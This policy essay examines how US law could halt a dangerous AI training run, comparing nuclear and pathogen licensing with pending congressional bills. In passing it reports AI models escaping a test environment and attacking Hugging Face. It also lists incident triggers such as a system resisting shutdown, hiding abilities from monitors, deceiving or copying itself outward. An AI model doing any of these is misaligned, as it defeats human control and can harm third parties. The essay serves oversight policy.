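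The NRC's quickest tool is an order, which it can make effective immediately if public health or safety requires it. Under the rule in force in July 2026 (eCFR, *Orders*), the NRC must state the violation or the hazardous conditions. The company has 20 days to answer and demand a hearing. It can also argue at once that the order is based on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error", and NRC staff then have five days to respond. The staff must show "adequate evidence", but the hearing officer may not suspend the order in the meantime. Even if the officer rules for the company, the order stays in effect until the commissioners decide otherwise.

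Safety officials without a licensing law often have to go to court before they can shut down a dangerous operation. Perez notes that a federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, because the Secretary of Labor must ask a judge to do it.

### Peach Bottom

On March 24, 1987, the NRC received a tip that operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping in the control room. A week later it ordered the plant's only running reactor to shut down within 36 hours. The order took effect as soon as it was issued, according to the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) reports the initial findings that, for at least five months, one or more control room staff had periodically slept or been inattentive on duty, and that managers either knew or should have known.

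The NRC's stated reason for acting, given in its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), was that it "no longer had reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely. There had been no accident, and the NRC did not claim that one was about to happen. For an official in the position of the one in Texas, the most useful feature of a licence is that the regulator needs only good reason to doubt the operator, as the NRC had here. A judge asked to stop a nuisance wants proof that harm is highly probable, and British ministers need an emergency.

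The NRC applied the same standard to the restart. Philadelphia Electric, which ran the plant, had to submit a plan for the NRC's approval. The NRC found the first version, from August 1987, inadequate because it did not address why the company had failed to notice its own problems. The company reorganised its management and revised the plan twice, and NRC staff accepted it in October 1988. The commissioners voted 3 to 0 to lift the order in April 1989, two years after the shutdown. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* put the cost to the company at about $250 million, including replacement power and its share of a $1.25 million fine. The NRC also proposed to fine 33 current or former operators $500 to $1,000 each, its first penalties against individual operators, according to the Los Angeles Times.

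Peach Bottom also shows how much discretion such a law leaves to the regulator. An NRC inspector had seen an operator apparently asleep there in June 1985, nearly two years before the shutdown, and the NRC had fined the plant four times for violations involving staff errors. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1987) found that the NRC had closed a few plants but not others with similar problems. The agency also had no general criteria for restarting a plant. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1989) recommended some, and the NRC adopted them in March 1990, almost a year after it let Peach Bottom reopen.

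In 2007, twenty years after the shutdown, a video showed people asleep at Peach Bottom again, but the NRC let the plant keep running. In *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, the Union of Concerned Scientists could see no reason for treating the two cases differently. One possible reason is that the people asleep in 2007 were security guards rather than reactor operators, but a company facing a two-year closure would want clearer rules about what leads to one.

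### Why the Atomic Energy Act does not cover AI

The NRC's powers depend on definitions in title 42, section 2014 of the U.S. Code. A "utilization facility" must be able to use significant quantities of special nuclear material, or be "peculiarly adapted for making use of atomic energy". AI chips meet neither test. The NRC can add a material to the list of special nuclear materials only if it can release substantial amounts of atomic energy. If the Texas data centre drew its 140 megawatts from a reactor next door, the NRC could close the reactor on safety grounds, but the company could buy electricity from the grid instead.

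Bullock and colleagues suggest a less obvious approach based on the Act's rules on nuclear secrets. "Restricted Data" includes all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, whoever produces it. An advanced model might derive such data from public sources. The Energy Department could therefore declare that models failing certain safety criteria are likely to produce Restricted Data, and could require permits for them. The Attorney General can already ask a court to block an expected violation of the Act.

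They think this is somewhat unlikely, partly because of the First Amendment. The Act's ban on disclosure also requires "reason to believe" that someone will use the data to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, which is hard to show about a model before anyone has used it. In Texas, the theory would fail for a simpler reason if the danger was hacking, because a model that can hack into power stations need not contain any information about bombs.

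### Registering dangerous pathogens

In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. Congress responded in 2002 with a law on "select agents", which are listed pathogens and toxins that could seriously threaten public health or agriculture. The Department of Health and Human Services, mainly through the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), runs the select agent programme with the Department of Agriculture.

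A laboratory must register before it possesses, uses or transfers anything on the list. Registration lasts up to three years and covers named agents, rooms and people. The FBI checks everyone who will have access against criminal, immigration and terrorism records. American citizens need this clearance too, although the deemed-export rule exempts them. Inspectors may arrive without notice.

Some experiments need separate approval even at a registered laboratory. One example is deliberately making a listed pathogen resistant to a drug, if the pathogen is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make the disease harder to control. In 2021 the government extended the requirement to certain experiments that combine the 2003 SARS virus with the virus that causes COVID-19. Researchers must get approval before starting, when nobody knows exactly how dangerous the result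 will be. The rule also forbids keeping the products of an unapproved experiment.

The CDC can suspend a registration if a laboratory breaks the rules or if public health and safety require it. The laboratory must then immediately stop using the agents, secure them against theft or release, and follow instructions on what to do with them. It can appeal in writing within 30 days.

None of this covers AI models. The 2002 law also tells the health department to set up "safeguard and security measures to prevent access" to listed agents by terrorists, and Bullock and colleagues consider whether that could support a licensing requirement for models that help people make those agents. They expect courts to reject that reading. They also discuss the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, which lets the government sue to stop anyone from "knowingly" developing a biological weapon or assisting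 a foreign state or organisation to do so. The ban on developing weapons applies even when no foreign party is involved, but nobody has used the law against a general technology that somebody else might misuse, and it would be hard to argue that a developer who hopes nobody will misuse its model is knowingly assisting.

### The suspensions at Texas A&M and Fort Detrick

In February 2006, a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis after helping to clean a chamber used to expose animals to Brucella bacteria. The rules required the university to report the infection to the CDC, but it did not. The infection came to light 14 months later, after a watchdog group called the Sunshine Project requested the university's records. The CDC stopped the Brucella work in April 2007. After learning that other workers had shown signs of exposure to Q fever, another listed disease, it suspended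 all of the university's select agent research on June 30. Inspectors then found more problems, including unapproved experiments and people with unauthorised access. The suspension ran into 2008, and in February of that year the university agreed to pay $1 million.

In July 2019 the CDC suspended select agent work at the Army's main biodefence laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland. A flood in 2018 had damaged the steam plant that sterilised the laboratory's waste water, and the chemical system that replaced it was unreliable. Inspectors also found that staff had failed to follow safety procedures. The CDC allowed some research to resume in November 2019 and the rest in late March 2020. The Army said no dangerous material had escaped.

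The Fort Detrick case is the better precedent for halting a dangerous project before it causes harm. A civilian regulator found weak containment and stopped work that the military considered important to national defence. A frontier developer would probably argue that its training run was important to competition with China, but under a licensing law that argument alone would not keep the run going. The Texas A&M case shows that registration and inspection may not give a regulator the evidence it needs, because the university was subject to both and outsiders still had to uncover the infection.

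### The pauses on gain-of-function research

The gain-of-function research that worries governments makes a pathogen more infectious or deadly in order to study it. The select agent rules cover some of this work, but many viruses are not on their list, and few types of experiment need approval in advance. When the government wanted to stop a wider range of experiments, it had to rely mainly on its control over its own research funding.

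On October 17, 2014, the White House announced a pause in new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals through the air. It asked researchers with existing grants or private funding to stop voluntarily. The National Institutes of Health halted about twenty projects and later let roughly half continue. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a review process for future grants.

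The limits of that approach became clear in 2022, when Boston University scientists put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto an early strain of the COVID-19 virus. Federal officials asked why nobody had consulted them. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and did not need their clearance.

President Trump ordered a second pause on May 5, 2025, in Executive Order 14292. It suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials wrote a new policy, due within 120 days. Officials missed that September deadline. The National Institutes of Health told scientists to suspend dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

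The order also gave officials 180 days to find a way to "govern, limit, and track" such research when it has no federal funding, and to propose legislation if they lacked the authority. This implies that a funding pause alone was not enough. The Risky Research Review Act, a bill from Senator Rand Paul, would let an independent board block dangerous projects, but again only those with federal funding.

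The government could use money in the same way with AI companies. Bullock and colleagues think courts would probably uphold safety conditions in federal AI contracts, and perhaps even a rule forbidding contractors to deal with developers who ignored those conditions. The Texas company has no federal contract. It might lose some suppliers under a rule about contractors, but it already owns its chips.

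### A licence for training

Mark and Scher use the NRC as one of their models for AI regulation. A reactor has traditionally needed a construction permit and then an operating licence. Mark and Scher suggest that AI developers, like reactor developers, should have to build in protection against accidents, such as keeping a model off the internet and preventing it from copying itself to outside systems. The table applies the main features of both licensing systems to a large training run.

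| | Nuclear power | Select agents | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled object | Reactors, plutonium and enriched uranium | Listed pathogens and toxins | The run, the cluster or the weights |
| Threshold | A quantity based on physics | Any amount of a listed microbe, or a set weight of toxin | A number of operations, such as 10^26 |
| Inspector | NRC staff based at the plant | CDC or Agriculture Department staff | A new body, or an existing one with new powers |
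| Stop | Order with immediate effect | Suspension of registration | End the computation and lock the checkpoints |
| Restart | After the NRC approves a plan | After the laboratory corrects the problems | After the model or its containment passes agreed tests |

If training runs above 10^26 operations had needed a licence, the Texas company would have applied for one before day 1, because its planned run is ten times that size. By day 60 an inspector would have seen the test results, and the official would only have to decide whether they would have justified refusing the licence in the first place. If the regulator moved as fast as the NRC did at Peach Bottom, the run would stop by about day 69. If the restart also took as long as Peach Bottom's, the chips would be idle or doing other work for two years.

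Physically stopping AI training would be easier than stopping work at a reactor or a pathogen laboratory. Operators must keep cooling a reactor after they shut it down, and a laboratory must still maintain its freezers after work stops. A data centre can save a checkpoint and end the computation within minutes. However, Perez warns that halting an AI agent in one place may leave it running elsewhere. If the company was already running earlier checkpoints as agents on other machines, an order covering only the main cluster would not stop them.

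### Where the comparison breaks down

Plutonium has few civilian uses, but the chips in the Texas cluster could also forecast the weather, design drugs or answer customers' questions. Requiring a licence to own advanced chips would therefore burden thousands of harmless users. The law could instead require licences for large training runs, just as the NRC licenses reactors and not everyone who buys steel or pumps. Such a law would cover only a handful of companies, but it would be harder to enforce, because a data centre training a model looks much like one serving customers, whereas an inspector can recognise a reactor from the road. The regulator would need records of what the chips were doing and a way to verify them.

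It is also hard to know how dangerous a model will be before training ends. The NRC's strictest security rules for nuclear material begin at 5,000 grams under a simple formula:

grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

Uranium-235 counts toward the threshold only if it is in uranium enriched to at least 20%. Two kilograms of plutonium reach the threshold, and they are equally useful to a bomb-maker whoever owns them. Nobody has a formula like this for AI. A training run on virus data might produce a dangerous model with far fewer than the 10^27 operations that might go into a harmless one.

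Mark and Scher would require developers to make a case for safety before development begins. For training, this could turn a licence into a formality or a ban, depending on how strictly officials judged a model that did not yet exist. The rule on restricted pathogen experiments offers a partial answer, because it depends on what the researcher intends to do. A regulator could likewise require approval for particular methods, such as training on data about making pathogens more transmissible, and make the rest of the run conditional on tests at fixed points. This seems workable for known dangers, but it would be less effective against abilities that nobody expected or thought to test for.

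Licensing can also cause long delays. The Southern Company applied in March 2008 for a licence to build and run two reactors in Georgia, and received it in February 2012. If an AI licence took that long, the Texas company could have completed its run twelve times while it waited. But a reactor's first operating licence can last 40 years, and a laboratory doesn't register again for every ordinary experiment. Similarly, an AI developer could hold one licence for several years and ask for further approval only when a run crossed a new threshold.

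The government controlled nuclear technology from the beginning, whereas AI companies are already training large models. The select agent law shows that Congress can also impose a licence on work already under way. Universities and companies had held the pathogens it covers for decades when it passed in June 2002, and the government phased in the full requirements by November 2003. Some laboratories destroyed their collections instead of registering.

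The most serious difference may be that model weights are easy to copy. An inspector can detect a theft of plutonium by weighing what remains, but copying a checkpoint leaves the original in place. Pathogens are a closer match because a few bacteria can grow into billions, which is why the select agent rules set no minimum amount for them. The rules also cover some genetic material that can produce a listed virus. But bacteria still have to be physically transported, while weights can be sent electronically across the world in a few hours.

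Copying weakens control over a finished model much more than it weakens a halt to training. Anyone who copied the Texas checkpoint on day 60 could run the half-trained model, but finishing the training would take the equivalent of another 56 days on 100,000 chips, which are much harder to hide than a copied checkpoint.

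## What a US law to stop training would need

Several bills written since 2025 would let federal officials stop a dangerous AI model, but most concern models that a company sells or is about to sell. Perez's survey, which covered systems already in operation, found few binding rules about stopping AI. Anyone drafting a law to stop the Texas run would therefore have little to copy.

Congress has passed none of these bills. Those already introduced will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors can change the wording if they reintroduce them.

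### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, order a company to shut down an AI system. Despite its name, the bill would probably not stop the Texas run.

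The main obstacle is the definition of a "covered entity". The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a company only if it makes its system available to a third party and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Texas company has no users and no revenue, so it would not be covered. Its model would meet the bill's separate size threshold, which is more than $100 million in computing costs to develop the system. At $4.8 million a day, the run passes that figure on day 21.

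The Secretary could try to widen the definition, since the bill tells the department to update it by rule within 90 days and every year thereafter. In doing so, the Secretary must consider, among other factors, the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI capabilities in national security. But the company would argue that updating a definition means adjusting it, not dropping the requirement that somebody outside the company can use the system.

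The official in Texas also has the wrong kind of evidence. Before issuing an order, the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. That means one of the following:

- the system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
- it conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
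- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

All of these count only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) This exclusion is reasonable because testers provoke bad behaviour deliberately, and companies might test less if every failure counted as an incident. But on day 60 the official has only test results.

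An incident could still happen during training, for instance if the model hid an ability from the company's monitoring software. It is less clear whether the July attack on Hugging Face would have counted as an incident. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test, but the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs.

The list of actions the Secretary can order is less of a problem. It includes stopping inference (running a trained model to produce answers), cutting off users and shutting the system down. It doesn't mention training. But the bill lists these only as actions that an order "may include", so the Secretary could argue that a halt to training was a proportionate response to an incident.

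A company that received an order on day 60 would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but asking would not suspend the order. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. Disobeying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, about four times what it costs to run the Texas cluster. The bill sets no end date for an order and no conditions for lifting one.

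### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) comes much closer to a power to halt training. Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed the bill on July 23 with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

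A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model could carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, escape its developer's control, or help someone make a weapon. A model that can break into power stations might well pose such a risk.

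The "imminent" requirement is easier to satisfy than it sounds, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Since those words describe the risk rather than the harm, the Secretary could argue on day 60 that the risk was already present, without showing that an attack was about to happen. A judge might still give "imminent" some of its ordinary meaning, but the definition is broader than the wording of the Texas governor's emergency power.

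The bill's weak point is its definition of a frontier model. A frontier model must be a "foundation model", which the bill defines as one "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". On day 60 the Texas company is still training the model and isn't using it yet, and nobody outside the company can use it. In *Circuit City v. Adams* (2001), the Supreme Court treated "in commerce" as narrower than "affecting commerce", which would help the company. The company could also point out that the bill uses the past tense, covering a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations.

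The government would reply that the run passed 10^26 operations on day 12. It would add that the bill defines a frontier developer to include a company that has only "initiated the training" of a frontier model, which makes little sense if a model must be finished before it counts. The company could answer that "development" still has a purpose on its reading, because companies often keep training models they already sell. A court would probably side with the government, since the word "development" would otherwise not apply to new models. But a company with $268 million left to spend would have good reason to fight the case. Congress could settle the question by adding models "in training" to the definition.

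If section 8 does apply, the Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The company would normally receive notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this if the danger was too urgent. A provisional order served on day 60 would lapse by day 105. The company would have until day 70 to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show "adequate evidence", the same standard that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff must meet.

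After that, the Secretary could issue a final order lasting 90 days, and could renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at the time. If the final order came on day 100, it would last until day 190. The civil penalty could be up to $10 million for each day of disobedience, so ignoring an order for the remaining 56 days could cost $560 million, slightly more than the cost of the entire run. A person who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

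Section 8 would also be the exclusive means by which anyone in the federal government, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could no longer use an is-informed letter for that purpose, though it might still use one by citing a different danger, such as foreign military intelligence. This seems a fair exchange if the new power covers training. If a court decided that an unfinished model was not a frontier model, neither the new power nor the exclusivity clause would apply to it, and officials would again have to reinterpret the Defense Production Act.

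### The SAFE AI Act and the bills about release

Trahan has since proposed a revised FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the least prescriptive of three serious proposals. The other two are the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. Unlike the July version, the revised FRONTIER Act would not override stronger state laws.

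The SAFE AI Act's sponsors want emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", in Rep. Sara Jacobs' words (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). If the final text uses "immediate" without defining it, the Texas company would argue that a model locked in a building poses no immediate danger to anyone.

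Another part of the draft might suit the Texas case better. Hashim and colleagues report that this part would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Such a limit wouldn't require an emergency. Suppose the regulator barred companies from training a model with more than three times the computation of the largest earlier run, and that run had used 10^26 operations. The Texas company would have to stop at 3 × 10^26 operations, which it would reach on day 35.

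The advantage of limiting computation is that a regulator can count operations during the run. But computation is an imperfect measure of capability, because better training methods can produce a stronger model from the same number of operations. If the law limited capability directly, the regulator would need to test the model during training and agree with the company on what counted as too large a jump.

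Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months. In that time, a company could complete four training runs as long as the one in Texas and be well into a fifth. Some delay is reasonable for measures that need new staff and testing methods, such as the draft's plan to place government evaluators inside AI companies. An emergency power needs much less preparation, and Congress could let it take effect immediately.

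Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime that would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That would give the regulator great influence over companies that want customers. The Texas company is not asking to release anything on day 60, so the requirement would not stop it from training.

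The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, an older bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025, has the same limitation. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before putting them on the market. The bill also calls for a plan for permanent oversight, which must recommend licensing requirements and analyse dangers such as self-replication and automated AI development, according to the text on Congress.wiki. Those dangers can arise before release, so the plan might eventually lead to a law about training, but the bill itself would not halt the Texas run.

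In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had also discussed a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models.

| Bill | Who decides | What it could stop | What sets it off | The Texas run on day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | Running a model and giving users access, perhaps training too | An incident outside structured testing | Very unlikely to be covered |
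| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Commerce Secretary | Development, deployment and internal use | Imminent catastrophic risk | Probably covered |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | New Commerce regulator | Dangerous models and overly fast growth in capabilities | Serious and immediate danger, or breach of a limit | Depends on the final wording |
| MONITOR Act | New Commerce regulator | Release without approval | A plan to release a model | Not covered by the approval requirement |
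| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Marketing a model without testing | A plan to market a model above the threshold | Not covered |

### Computing thresholds and dangerous abilities

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises shutdown proposals for assuming that somebody can recognise an imminent catastrophe. This is a fair criticism of the bills in Congress, which describe the harm they are meant to prevent in more detail than they describe the evidence that would justify an order.

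A computing threshold is the easiest trigger to apply, because a company knows roughly how many operations a training run will use before starting it. The bills set their thresholds differently, and the Kill Switch Act uses dollars at current cloud prices. At the Texas cluster's running cost, $100 million buys 1.8 × 10^26 operations, nearly twice the FRONTIER Act's threshold. If equally fast chips cost half as much, $100 million would buy 3.6 × 10^26, so the Kill Switch Act would gradually exempt larger runs without anyone deciding that they were safe.

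The FRONTIER Act sets the number of operations and lets officials raise it but not lower it. If researchers found a way to train a dangerous biology model with 10^25 operations, the Commerce Department would have to ask Congress for a new law.

Neither kind of threshold shows that a particular model is dangerous. A more sensible law would use the amount of computation to decide which companies must report their training runs and admit evaluators, and use test results to decide which runs must stop. The law could name the dangers, and the regulator could publish the tests and the scores that would justify an order to stop.

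Under the FRONTIER Act, if the Secretary has published methods for assessing a risk, the department must apply them before making the finding that a final order requires. But section 8 does not require the Secretary to publish any, so the department would have more freedom if it never did. A law to halt training should require publication, except for details that would help someone build a weapon.

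### Companies with no customers

The standard case has some basis in fact. The founders of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up, said in 2024 that they would sell nothing until they had built superintelligence. The company was nonetheless worth $32 billion, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay about the FRONTIER Act on the forum LessWrong. A law that covers only companies with large revenues could miss a developer like this.

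The FRONTIER Act applies no revenue test to emergency orders, but it applies one to most of the duties that would provide evidence for them. A company counts as a "large frontier developer" only if it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that large developers must publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and report catastrophic risks from internal use. The very largest must also retain a licensed outside verifier, who must tell the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

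The Texas company has no revenue, so it would owe none of this. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, such as a theft of the weights, a loss of control, or deception by the model outside a test designed to elicit it, but not a bad test result. *Congress moves at tech pace* objects that the bill lets the government see a lot but act only on large events. The government would have the opposite problem with the Texas company, because it could act but would see almost nothing.

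Congress could fix this by basing the reporting duties on computation alone. In September a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged Senate leaders to require independent audits, and called for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". For the standard case, examining a model just before internal deployment is too late, because the company could finish training before it used the model for anything. Evaluators would need access to checkpoints at fixed stages of the training run.

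### The saved weights and the restart

An order to stop training has to specify what happens to the checkpoint from day 60. The Kill Switch Act would require the company to preserve the weights and the system's activity logs, then confirm that it had carried out the order. Officials would have to verify that confirmation, by inspecting the site if necessary. Preserving the weights keeps the evidence, allows the run to resume if the order was a mistake, and makes it harder for the company to claim that the government has destroyed its property.

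Keeping the weights also leaves a dangerous file for someone to steal, so a halt law should require the company to secure them. The company could encrypt the checkpoint and give the regulator part of the key, so that neither could open the file alone. It could also record a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, which would reveal any later change. None of this would prove that the company had not kept another copy, so the regulator would still need to inspect its storage and monitor how the chips were used.

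The FRONTIER Act does not require a company to preserve weights, but it does address a company that stops the main run and keeps improving the checkpoint. Unless the Secretary says otherwise, an order also covers models that the company makes by modifying the original or by training largely on the original's weights or answers. The order binds anyone who knowingly helps the company continue, which would include a cloud provider that had actual notice of the order.

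The bill also handles restarting better. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the company meets them or the danger has passed. The company can apply at any time and must receive an answer within 14 days. Peach Bottom's owners had no such assurance when their reactor closed for two years. If the danger comes from poor containment, the conditions could be a list of repairs followed by a new test. They would be much harder to write if the danger came from an ability the model had learned, because the company might be unable to remove it without starting again from an earlier checkpoint.

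### Review and compensation

Neither bill provides a quick hearing before a judge. Under the FRONTIER Act, courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until the Secretary issues a final one. The Texas company could therefore lose 40 days of training, from day 60 to day 100, before a judge considered whether the evidence was adequate. After that, the federal district court in Washington would have ten days to set a schedule.

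Congress could keep the immediate halt and still require a judge to review the evidence within about a week. The judge would only have to decide whether officials had enough evidence to keep the run stopped while experts tested the model, not whether the model was dangerous.

A halt law also needs a rule for missed deadlines. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework under which developers could release a model if government testers did not finish in time. The strength of that check would depend on how many testers the government hired. The Kill Switch Act has the opposite default, because the Secretary can reject a company's petition by ignoring it. A fairer rule for a halt would let the order continue for a short fixed period and then lapse unless officials justified it.

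Under the bills, a company would get no compensation for a mistaken halt. A 45-day provisional order would cost the Texas company about $216 million if its chips sat idle, though the company could reduce the loss by using them for other work. Compensating every halted company would make officials careful, but it would also reward developers for starting runs that the government had to stop. A better compromise might be to pay only if a court found that the government had lacked adequate evidence.

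### Objections to creating the power

The most serious objection is that a President could use a halt power to punish a company or help its rivals. The government's treatment of Anthropic this year, part of which a court found to be unlawful retaliation, shows that this risk is real. An order to stop training would be more powerful than a blacklisting or an export order because it could keep a company from ever finishing its next model.

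The FRONTIER Act contains several safeguards against this. The Secretary must explain a final order in writing and publish it, and must send Congress a copy of every order within three days. The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order against the same work unless the facts are materially different. But the bill does not require the Secretary to publish provisional orders, which are the easiest to abuse. It also lets the Secretary overrule the department's head of AI security after consulting them.

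The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed would help if their findings carried legal weight. For example, Congress could forbid the Secretary to continue an order beyond the first week unless independent evaluators had confirmed the danger. Schiff (2026) argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that legislation should require such monitors at all companies. The law would also need to protect the evaluators from dismissal, since a company that could dismiss them might get a favourable report.

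A company can support evaluators without supporting a strong power to stop a model. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably make preventing the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

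Officials would probably also stop safe runs by mistake often. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 large runs are dangerous, and a test detects 90% of those but also wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. It would flag 18 dangerous runs and 98 safe ones, so about 84% of the halts would be mistakes. If officials halted only runs that also failed a second, equally accurate test with independent errors, they would halt about 16 dangerous runs and 10 safe ones. But nearly four of the 20 dangerous runs would continue, up from two with a single test.

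This is a good reason to make the first order short and use the time for a different kind of test, but it is a weaker argument against having the power at all. A week's halt would cost the Texas company about $34 million if its chips sat idle, which is worth paying to remove a 3.4% chance of $1 billion in damage.

Companies might respond to the law by testing less, so that they had no bad results to report. A power that relied on voluntary testing would make this worse. The law would need to require the tests, have outsiders run some of them, and punish companies that conceal results more severely than those that report them. Protecting employees who report concealment would also help.

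Another common objection is that a halt would make the United States lose its lead over rivals, especially China. Even supporters of regulation take this seriously, and Obernolte presents the FRONTIER Act as a way to keep the country "the global leader in AI". Stopping one training run would mostly set back one company relative to other American developers, who could carry on. A limit on capability growth across the whole industry would do more damage to the national lead, as would repeated halts that persuaded developers to build their data centres abroad.
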